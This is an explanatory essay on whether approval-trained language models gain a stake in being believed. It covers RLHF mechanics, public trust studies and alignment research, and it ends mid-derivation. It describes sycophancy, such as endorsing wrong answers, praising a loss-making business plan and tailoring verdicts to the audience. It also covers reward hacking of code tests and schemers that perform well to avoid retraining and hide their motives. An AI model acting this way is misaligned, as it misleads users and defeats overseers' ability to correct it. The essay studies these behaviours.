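# Do models trained on approval acquire a stake in having their outputs accepted?

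## What is approval training, and why do people think machine outputs are disinterested?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Much of this further training is approval training, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that other models, standing in for people, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

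Many users treat a chatbot's answer as disinterested because a machine seems to gain nothing from being believed. Yet models trained on approval often flatter users, overstate their confidence and rate their own answers favorably. In a person, this behavior would suggest a stake in being believed. Whether it suggests anything similar in a model depends partly on what the training does.

### From text predictor to assistant

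Training begins with the base model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run a huge amount of text through it and adjust the weights so that each actual next word becomes slightly more probable. Nobody grades the output for truth or helpfulness at this stage. If someone types "My sourdough came out flat. What went wrong?" into a base model, it may well continue writing as the same person, adding that they followed the recipe exactly, because a post on a baking forum is likely to continue that way.

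Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with imitation. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers then train the model on those examples with the same next-word procedure. The model now answers the question about the bread, but it gives a different answer on each run because it draws its words at random according to their probabilities. Imitation alone gives no good way to rank one passable answer above another.

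To collect preferences for the ranking, developers sample two answers to the sourdough question. Answer A is that the starter was too weak and that three days of extra feeding will fix the next loaf. Answer B is that a weak starter, too short a rise or too long a rise can each flatten a loaf, followed by a question about how long the dough stood. An annotator, someone hired to compare answers, picks A without having seen the loaf. A is clear and includes a plan, while B leaves her with more work to do. In the simplest version, the dataset records that A beat B but not why.

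Annotators cannot read the vast number of answers that the next stage generates, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula gives two responses with equal scores an even chance of winning. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, A has a 69% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, so the model learns to predict what annotators will like. If annotators cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a confident guess, their choices give the reward model no direct way to distinguish the two.

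Then comes the reinforcement step. The assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it was trained on, and the assistant can drift towards strange outputs that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

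$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the assistant now gives the answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Pretend that A and B are the only answers available and that the starting model gave A 30% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, A rises to 68%. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it rises to 99.9%, on exactly the same scores. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, with much the same aim.)

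The word "reward" can mislead because here it means a number in the rule for changing the weights, rather than something that somebody receives and may enjoy. The assistant need not have any access to this number while it writes. A typical chatbot's weights also don't change during a conversation, so a user's rejection of the sourdough answer affects them only if the company later uses that reaction in another round of training.

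### Where the reward comes from

The annotator's click is one source of reward. A second is another language model, which reads the two sourdough answers and picks one, often using a written list of principles. This is far cheaper than hiring people, and it passes on the judging model's preferences. The third source is a program that checks the result. A program can't check advice about a loaf it has no data on, but it can run code meant to sort a list and check whether the list comes out in order. It can also compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

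Human preference and a model's judgement are approval in the ordinary sense, or close to it, but a checking program only records whether code passes or fails. Researchers call all three graders, and experiments on how models behave towards graders use all three. If a model learns to write code that passes the tests without doing the job, it has learned to exploit a checking program, which is poor evidence about approval training in particular.

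### The folk claim

Some people trust machines because they think machines have no motive to mislead. A human adviser who benefits from being believed, such as a salesman or a colleague defending an old decision, has a reason to slant the truth. They infer that a machine's output is free of this bias because the machine gains nothing from being believed.

This belief is narrower than the belief that machines are accurate. Someone can accept it and still expect a chatbot to make mistakes, repeat the prejudices in its training text or serve the company that sells it. The doubtful step is inferring that a machine with no motive must produce disinterested outputs. In humans, this kind of slant comes from a motive, so it should disappear without one. In a model, it could come directly from the annotators' clicks, whether or not the model gains anything.

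The idea that machines are disinterested is older than chatbots. *Heartless Rulez!* describes an ideal of "mechanical objectivity", which values machines because they have no will and so no temptation to bend a rule. Communication researchers study a related mental shortcut, the machine heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (2024) defines it as people's assumption that automated systems perform better, and develops a seven-item scale for it from three surveys with a total of 1,129 respondents. The descriptions associated with the heuristic include "fair", but also "expert", "efficient" and "rigid", so a high score only partly reflects a belief about motives.

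Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes a 2019 experiment in which 160 people booked a flight through either a human or a machine chat agent, which then asked for their credit card details. Participants who scored high on trust in machines were more willing to give the machine their card number. For those without that trust, the kind of agent made no difference. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the two researchers, suggested that people may think machines do not gossip or have designs on their data, though the experiment measured general trust in machines and did not test that specific belief. He also warned that the people running the machine may have such designs.

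The most direct test concerns compliance officers, whose job is to see that a company follows ethical rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments in which people read about an AI or a human in this role. In the third, 299 participants read about a bank and rated the officer's ulterior motives on a seven-point scale, giving the human an average of 4.36 and the AI 3.02. Participants also rated the bank more favorably when the AI did the job (5.24 against 4.21), and in a statistical analysis the difference in suspected motives accounted for part of that advantage. The design probably widened the gap in suspected motives, because everyone read that the bank paid its executives according to profit, which strongly suggests a motive for a human officer but none for an AI.

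The fourth experiment tried to remove the difference by telling some of its 601 participants that the officer, human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Suspicion rose for both, but it was still higher for the human (5.34) than for the AI (4.84). Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a deep-seated belief about human self-interest. However, the AI with a bad record also drew considerably more suspicion than the human with no record, who scored 3.64. So people can suspect a machine of ulterior motives, but they assume it has none until they are given a reason to think otherwise.

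In the last experiment, participants explained their answers in their own words. 35% mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives when the job was to enforce existing rules, compared with 18% when the job was to decide what the rules should be. Even for enforcement, the average preference was slightly on the human side of the middle, at 46.89 on a scale where 100 meant a strong preference for the AI.

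People can thus believe a machine is disinterested and still not want it to decide. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human manager decided and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average rating was +4.18. Yet 76.7% preferred the human, and participants on the whole thought the human would give them a better chance. One participant explained that the machine would not take their charm into account. In a second study with 369 people, 63% chose a human decider biased in their favour and only 19% chose one biased against them, so disinterest appealed to them mainly as protection against unfavourable bias.

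Some findings that seem to support the folk claim measure something else. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) asked 100 people to rate whether an AI, or a typical person, decides by feeling (1) or by reason (9). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. But a decision-maker guided by reason can still be selfish, and the paper compares the popular picture of AI to *Homo economicus*, economic theory's model of a person who calculates how to maximise his own advantage. People who believe that AI decides by reason may still expect it to pursue its own interests.

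People disagree about whether AI is neutral. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, a June 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, 35% called generative AI a neutral tool, 39% disagreed and 26% were unsure. The question was about built-in assumptions, so it bears on motives only indirectly. In *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular chatbot users in the United States and India for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that one American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information. Another interviewee worried that chatbots might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. In an experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated the same ChatGPT-written advice as less effective and lower in quality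 when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it.

How much of this rests on anything the machine does? Rather little, to judge from an experiment by Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, with their colleague Pattie Maes. They told 310 people, before a half-hour session with a mental health chatbot, that it had no motives, that it cared about them or that it would try to deceive them. The description had no bearing on which chatbot a person got: half of each group used one built on the language model GPT-3, the other half a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. By the account in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it cared came away believing so, and 79% of those told that it had no motives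 accepted that. Only 44% accepted the claim of bad intent. (Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* puts this last figure at 24%; on either number the hostile description was much the hardest to believe.)

People who thought the chatbot was caring also rated its advice as more effective. They wrote to it more warmly and got warmer replies, so their belief partly created the evidence for it. Every group received some description of the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what people assume without one. It does show that a single sentence can lead most people to believe that a chatbot has motives or that it has none, and that an impression of neutrality formed in conversation is weak evidence of neutrality.

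### Nothing to lose

Other people start from the same premise but distrust the machine. They reason that a speaker with nothing to lose by being wrong has no reason to take care to be right. In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Roy (2026) argues that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation tie human speech to its consequences, and that all of them require a lasting agent whose future can get worse. MIT News quotes Roy's line that, with a language model, these stakes "have nowhere to attach". An engineering manager interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability among AI practitioners, made the point more bluntly: "we cannot put an algorithm to jail."

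*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that people normally judge testimony partly by its source, including what the speaker stands to gain, whether their reputation is at risk, and how often they have been right before. The paper argues that readers have no real basis for applying these checks to a language model, so they rely on a persona they have constructed from its manner. On this view, a model's lack of a stake makes it harder to assess and does not make it trustworthy.

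A stake can make a human speaker more or less reliable. A surgeon's reputation gives her a reason to check the scan twice, but also a reason to play down a mistake afterwards. A surgeon with no reputation to protect would have neither reason, so we can't tell whether a speaker is reliable just from knowing that it has no stake. Its reliability depends on what shapes its words instead, and for an assistant, a good part of that is its training.

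Training also gives some reason to doubt the shared premise that nothing happens to a model when people reject its outputs. The premise is roughly right within one conversation, but during training, the click against answer B helped to make answers like B rarer. This sort of correction can amount to very little, however. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses the example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself, which comes from the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who treat being open to sanction as a condition of making assertions. Hardly anyone would say that the thermometer stands behind its readings. The paper explains that the thermometer lacks other things that go with assertion, such as the ability to explain or defend its output, and that chatbots probably have many of these to at least some degree.

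## What would it mean for a trained model to have a stake?

A person whose stake in a decision threatens their judgement is usually said to have a conflict of interest. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one whenever she decides whether to prescribe its drug. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, distinguishes between primary and secondary interests. The doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, which her role commits her to put first. Her secondary interest is money, though it could also be promotion, recognition or a favor to a friend. The conflict is the risk that the secondary interest will have too much influence on her decisions about the primary one.

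On this definition, the doctor has a conflict of interest even if the shares never change a prescription. If they do change one, she may not notice. Institutions therefore regulate circumstances rather than motives, partly because outsiders can rarely tell why a doctor chose one drug over another, and partly because a serious attempt to find out would be slow and would invade her privacy. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) also focuses on the threat to good judgement. It revises an older definition by the philosopher Michael Davis, under which a person has a conflict of interest when they must exercise judgement on another's behalf and have an interest that tends to interfere with it.

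Much of this carries over to a chatbot. A user who asks whether a mole looks dangerous relies on the answer much as a patient relies on a doctor's, so accuracy is the primary interest. Approval training creates a risk that pleasing answers will displace accurate ones, and we can identify that risk from how the model was trained, without a theory of its motives. It is less clear who holds the secondary interest. The company has one because it earns more when users come back, which gives the company an ordinary conflict of interest. Whether the model also has one depends on what we count as an interest.

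The reasons for not examining motives are also weaker for language models. A researcher can rerun the same conversation with a model a thousand times with a single detail changed, which a hospital can't do with a consultation. Claims about what drives a model's answers are therefore at least partly testable.

### Four senses of a stake

The claim that a model has a stake in having its outputs accepted could mean any of four things, ordered here from the weakest claim about the model to the strongest.

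| Sense | What it requires | What would count as evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Training that rewarded similar outputs | The tendency shrinks or reverses in a copy trained on opposite preferences | Answers grow longer because annotators favored long ones |
| Trained habit | A rewarded behavior that no longer depends on the prospect of acceptance | The behavior persists when the conversation shows that it will count against the answer | The model keeps opening with compliments after the user asks it to stop |
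| Approval-tracking | Some representation of what a user or grader will accept, which affects the output | The output changes when that belief changes and nothing else relevant does | The model backs a tax for a user who likes it and opposes it for one who doesn't |
| Welfare interest | A model for which things can go better or worse | Reasons, beyond the behavior, to think that it has experiences or real desires | A model that suffers when users reject its answers, if such a model exists |

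Suppose a user uploads a plan for a meal-delivery business that will sell each meal for $10 but spend $12 making and delivering it, with no explanation of how the costs will come down. The assistant replies that the plan is strong and that the founder should start approaching investors.

This praise is a selection effect if it exists because training rewarded similar replies. Perhaps annotators comparing reviews of business plans tended to prefer the encouraging one, and the reward model learned to do the same. The assistant could then give the praise without representing the annotators, the user or approval. To check, developers could train a second copy of the same starting model on the choices of annotators who liked blunt reviews. If that copy points out the $2 loss, the annotators' preferences caused the praise. Comparing the assistant with its base model would be a weaker check, because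 the assistant has also been trained to imitate example answers, and it may have learned the praise from polite ones.

Now suppose the user adds that a friend wrote the plan, that she is deciding whether to lend him money, and that she will throw out any review that skips the problems. An assistant that still praises the plan is acting out of trained habit rather than trying to get its review accepted, unless it misread the message. A tester should therefore confirm separately that the model can tell which kind of review this user would accept.

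If the assistant instead turns critical when it reads about the loan, it may be tracking approval, but some of the change is appropriate, because someone who asks for problems should hear more about them. Its verdict on the pricing is a better test, because whether the business loses money on each meal doesn't depend on who is asking. If the assistant tells the founder that the pricing is workable and tells the lender that it isn't, it is fitting its judgement to its audience.

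The audience may also be a grader. A founder may want praise while the model has reason to believe that the grader rewards finding the pricing error. Researchers call tracking a grader's approval "reward-seeking", and some test for it by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

A model that tracks approval might seek it for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the two cases to engineers who design widgets to get good performance reviews. One engineer values the reviews themselves, while the other wants them because they lead to a raise and eventually a nicer house. An assistant like the second engineer might praise the meal business because it expects low-scoring replies to bring retraining, which could change one of its other goals. An assistant that valued approval for its own sake would write the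 same reply.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) describes an "honest test" that could in principle separate some of these motives. Developers credibly offer the model a high reward for behavior that is plainly harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward for its own sake takes the offer, even knowing that developers will then try to train this tendency out of it, but a model that wants to stay in use has a reason to decline and hide its motive.

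The assistant has a welfare interest in having its review accepted only if rejection would be bad for the assistant itself, and no wording of the review could establish that. A stronger claim also doesn't always include the weaker ones. Habit and approval-tracking are rival explanations of a given piece of praise, though one model can show habits in some settings and track approval in others. A model could also have a welfare that doesn't depend on what people think of its reviews.

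### After release, no reward arrives

The main argument against any stake is that a released model usually gets no reward and its weights stay fixed, so the assistant neither gains from the founder's delight nor loses from his anger.

The factual premise has exceptions. Carlsmith generally assumes that developers will keep monitoring, sampling and rewarding a model's interactions after release, and Mallen thinks this is quite plausible.

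Even where the premise holds, it doesn't rule out the weaker senses of having a stake. Selection effects and trained habits come from past reward and can persist after it stops. Similarly, people probably like sweet things because sweetness used to signal energy, yet they keep drinking diet cola, which provides almost none.

Approval-tracking is less clear. It requires only that the model's output depend on what it believes will win acceptance, and a model can act on that belief even when no reward follows. Mallen admits to "genuine ambiguity" about what a model that sought only reward would do once it no longer expected any. It might behave as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. Or it might have learned to pursue something that used to precede reward, such as code that passes its tests, and continue to pursue it after release. Companies also withdraw models that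 disappoint, so a released model that aimed to stay in use would still have a reason to please.

The argument does refute the idea that a released model typically receives reward in exchange for each answer someone accepts. But a model doesn't receive reward in exchange for its answers during training either. Whether it would pursue reward, or the approval behind it, depends on how training has changed the model.

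### Does reward become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer" by default. He uses the term for a system that reliably chooses getting reward over doing its task when it can't have both. His example is a robot that learns to put trash in a can. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button, and the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as those for recognizing trash, reaching for it, and dropping it in the can. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training hasn't strengthened any interest in doing so. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button could train it to care about the button, and it would then put away less trash.

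Turner also disputes the opposing case's inference that because training selects for reward, it must produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it did not produce creatures whose overriding aim is to do so. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red things just as much as seeking reward.

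Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Unless developers take extraordinary care with the reward, the two policies will sometimes differ, and training will then favor the one that earns more. Christiano agreed that training won't find the best possible policy and that trained systems probably aren't purely optimizing anything, but he still thought a policy's higher score was a strong reason to expect it over another. He also thought the comparison with people was weak, because a lot goes on in human brains besides learning from reward, and people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving descendants. Turner answered that Christiano had explained why the outcome should happen but not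 the steps that would lead to it.

Whether approval training favors a model that reads its audience depends on whether annotators want different things. Suppose that 80% of annotators like encouraging reviews, 20% like blunt ones, and the prompt always shows which kind of annotator is reading. A model that encourages everyone writes the preferred kind of review 80% of the time. A model that reads the cue does so every time, so training should favor it, as Christiano's argument predicts. If all the annotators like encouragement, the two models write the same reviews and earn the same rewards. Turner's point then applies, because the reward gives no reason to expect the more calculating model. Even mixed audiences don't prove Christiano right, because a model with two narrow habits, encouraging founders and being blunt with lenders, would also score 100%.

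Turner's argument is compatible with another kind of stake. The robot ends up caring about trash because dealing with trash regularly came before the reward. In approval training, someone liking the answer regularly comes before the reward, so a model could come to aim at pleasing readers without caring about the reward itself. It could also pick up other things that annotators tend to reward, such as a warm or confident tone, without caring about readers.

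From the start, Turner allowed that reward might become a weaker, secondary value, and wrote that he had not yet tried to analyze how starting from a language model would change the claim. He has since conceded that the starting point matters. The robot begins training with no concept of reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard training.

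### Why training might favor models that care about doing well

Carlsmith calls a model that values reward for its own sake a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". An episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. For the meal-delivery review, the episode might be the single reply. Such a model understands how its developers evaluate it and aims at some part of that process, perhaps the reward model's score.

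Carlsmith grants that nothing in the structure of reinforcement learning guarantees that a model will aim at reward, but thinks it is natural to expect this goal. A model that understands its situation and aims at reward will tend to behave in ways that earn it. Developers can expose many other goals more easily. For example, if a model does well in training out of curiosity, developers can put it in situations where curiosity doesn't earn reward, and training will then penalize the goal.

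A model could also seek approval as a means to other goals. If good performance in training helps a model gain power later, then a very wide range of long-term goals would give it a reason to perform well. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that a model would perform well for this reason if it was coherently goal-directed, understood its own situation and was somewhat better than human, and if developers trained it by ordinary methods on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks. This is a personal estimate about power-seeking, so it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot flatters someone in order to be liked.

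Mallen fits these ideas into a more general theory, the behavioral selection model. A "cognitive pattern" is any computation inside an AI that affects its behavior, and a pattern gains influence when the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. Mallen imagines a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A pattern aimed at writing correct code would get less than the maximum reward, because some tests contain mistakes and the reward model's scores depend partly on things other than correctness.

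Several different motivations could earn a model the maximum reward. A "fitness-seeker" aims at reward itself, or at something else close to the cause of its own continued influence. A "schemer" wants something that influence would later make possible, as the house-buying engineer does. A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower drives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for writing text that the reward model likes. Of the three, the kludge is closest to a bundle of trained habits, some of which operate only in certain settings.

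*Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's 2026 follow-up for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes fitness-seekers by how far their concern extends. One might want a high score for the current episode, another might care only about reinforcement for its current action, and a third might care only about being deployed, whatever its score. These differences could matter to the founder of the meal business, because a frank review may annoy him today but still help keep the assistant deployed if its developers value frankness.

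All these motivations can earn full reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which of them training will produce, and Mallen considers other pressures. One goal that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to store than many narrow drives, and it handles unfamiliar tasks better, but narrow drives work faster. Schemers must do extra reasoning about a distant goal, and if that reasoning never changes what they do in training, it may disappear, leaving a plain reward-seeker. But if developers use only a handful of graders, one drive per grader could be enough, and the model need not develop a general concern with approval.

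Carlsmith's and Mallen's theories both require a model that knows enough about its training to aim at the grading, and training that is varied and intense enough to select against narrow habits. Mallen doubts that current training is that thorough. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from predicting text. Chance events early in training may also matter, since a model that loses reward for a trick a few times and never tries it again will miss a subtler version that would have earned reward. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

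Mallen also uses "motivation" to describe only a pattern in a model's inputs and outputs, without claiming that the model has an internal mechanism resembling wanting. A tendency to close every bracket it opens would qualify. A researcher could therefore show that a model seeks reward in Mallen's sense without showing that reward matters to it.

### When acceptance would matter to the model itself

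*Utilitarianism and Interests* distinguishes what is in someone's interests from what someone is interested in. A smoker is interested in cigarettes, though they are not in her interests. If a model's outputs track approval, that would suggest, at most, that the model is interested in having them accepted. Acceptance would be in the model's interests only if acceptance were good for it or rejection were bad for it.

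Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an unfulfilled desire can harm someone who never becomes aware of it, and what a model needs to have a stake depends on the answer. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts classical utilitarians, who hold that it can't, with the philosopher R. M. Hare, who holds that it can. On the classical view, a model with no experiences would have nothing at stake when the founder rejects its review. On a view like Hare's, it might be enough for the model to have wanted the founder to accept the review, even though it gets no reward after release. We would still have to decide whether the model has desires or only tendencies that look like them from outside.

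Behavior alone can't settle whether a model has a stake in approval, because systems that nobody suspects of having welfare also track approval. A marketing program, for example, tries out subject lines and keeps the ones people open. Language models adjust to approval in far more sophisticated ways and can also talk about themselves, but approval training affects what they say. Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could cheerfully say yes, or it could explain that it wants many things "in some senses", that some of them would definitely not help humans, and that it can't put all of its decision-making into human words. Annotators would plausibly prefer the cheerful answer even if the other were truer, so training would make the cheerful answer more common whatever the model wanted, if anything.

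The same difficulty affects outputs that sound like distress when a user rejects an answer. To interpret them, we would need a theory of what makes any system capable of faring well or badly, and evidence from inside the model that bears on that theory. Researchers can test for habits and approval-tracking without either.

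## Does approval training make models agree with the user?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is the fault people most often blame on approval training. Much of the research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2) on four kinds of free-text task.

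In one task, a user asked for comments on a math solution, an argument or a poem, and sometimes added a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than those on the same text without the remark. The assistants commented more positively on texts the user claimed to like or to have written, and more negatively on texts the user claimed to dislike.

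In another task, the user asked a factual question and hinted at an answer. GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen when asked for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate. But in an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user suggested nitrogen while saying they were really not sure, and GPT-4 replied that this was correct. Hinting at a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%. LLaMA 2 was affected the most and GPT-4 the least.

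The assistants also went along with users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. For example, when a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant often discussed it as Plath's, though it could name Donne if asked. In the remaining task, the assistants often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them.

### What annotators rewarded

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature contributed to a response being chosen. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices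 on pairs it had not been trained on, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favored truthful responses, and the two preferences conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

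Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the conflict between agreeing with users and correcting them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

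These crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up, so some of them may have believed the wrong answer. The wrong answers were also unusually convincing, because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 drafts. The experiment is better evidence of what very persuasive flattery could lead a grader to accept than of how often graders make mistakes under ordinary conditions.

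Optimizing for high scores from the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from another model, the chosen drafts followed users' hints less and repeated fewer of their mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning. They concluded that human preferences were part of the cause of sycophancy.

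### More recent measurements

Many requests for advice have no correct answer that a model could abandon to agree with the user. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such requests to measure "social sycophancy", defined as excessive protection of the user's face. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The study compared replies from 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with human replies on 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies (humans 22%), avoided direct guidance in 84% (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% (humans 60%).

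Part of this difference may be ordinary warmth. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts acknowledging a user's feelings as sycophancy. Its experiments include deliberately cold replies that pass ELEPHANT's three scorers, but most of these replies fail FIGS's own check for appropriate validation.

Another part of ELEPHANT avoids this objection. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and each model then gave a one-word verdict on both versions. On average, the models said that neither person was in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model. A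 few of these verdicts may be reasonable, because each version gives only one person's account and a rewritten story can leave out the worst of what its narrator did, but that would not explain why some models cleared both people four times as often as others.

In the widest recent comparison, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. When the models had no information about the user beyond the message, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Developers of assistants like these commonly use approval training, so this wide range suggests that such training needn't leave a model sycophantic.

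Agreement also depended on the user. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

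### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a small preference for agreement can become a larger change in behavior. For the user who thinks the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a possible response. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if $y$ endorses the user's view and 0 if it corrects it.

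The starting point is the best possible solution to the reinforcement step, in which training multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this step, which may already have learned from example answers. $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ over that model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the strength of optimization, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ that set the penalty on drift earlier. A larger $\beta$ now means reward changes the model more.

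The new rate of agreement is the average of $A$ under $\pi^\star_\beta$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[A e^{\beta r}]/Z_x(\beta)$, with the average taken over the old model's responses. Subtracting the old rate, $\mathbb{E}[A]$, gives the change:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[A e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z_x(\beta)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, e^{\beta r})}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Agreement rises if the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is positive and falls if it is negative. The covariance is positive if agreeing responses tend to have larger exponential weights than correcting ones.

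When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and $Z_x(\beta)$ is close to 1. The constant 1 adds nothing to the covariance, so the change is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)$.

This becomes simpler still because $A$ is always 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the old rate of agreement, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average rewards for agreeing and correcting responses. Then

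$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = p\,\bar r_1 - p\,\big(p\,\bar r_1 + (1-p)\,\bar r_0\big) = p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

Shapira and colleagues call the difference $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$ the mean reward gap, $\Delta^{\text{mean}}(x)$. To a first approximation, agreement changes by $\beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta^{\text{mean}}(x)$.

Suppose that the model initially says nitrogen 40% of the time and that agreeing responses score 0.5 higher on average. Then $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, and multiplying by the gap gives 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the rate rises by 0.012, to about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 2 the approximation is no longer safe, but we can calculate the exact rate if every agreeing response has the same reward and so does every correcting one:

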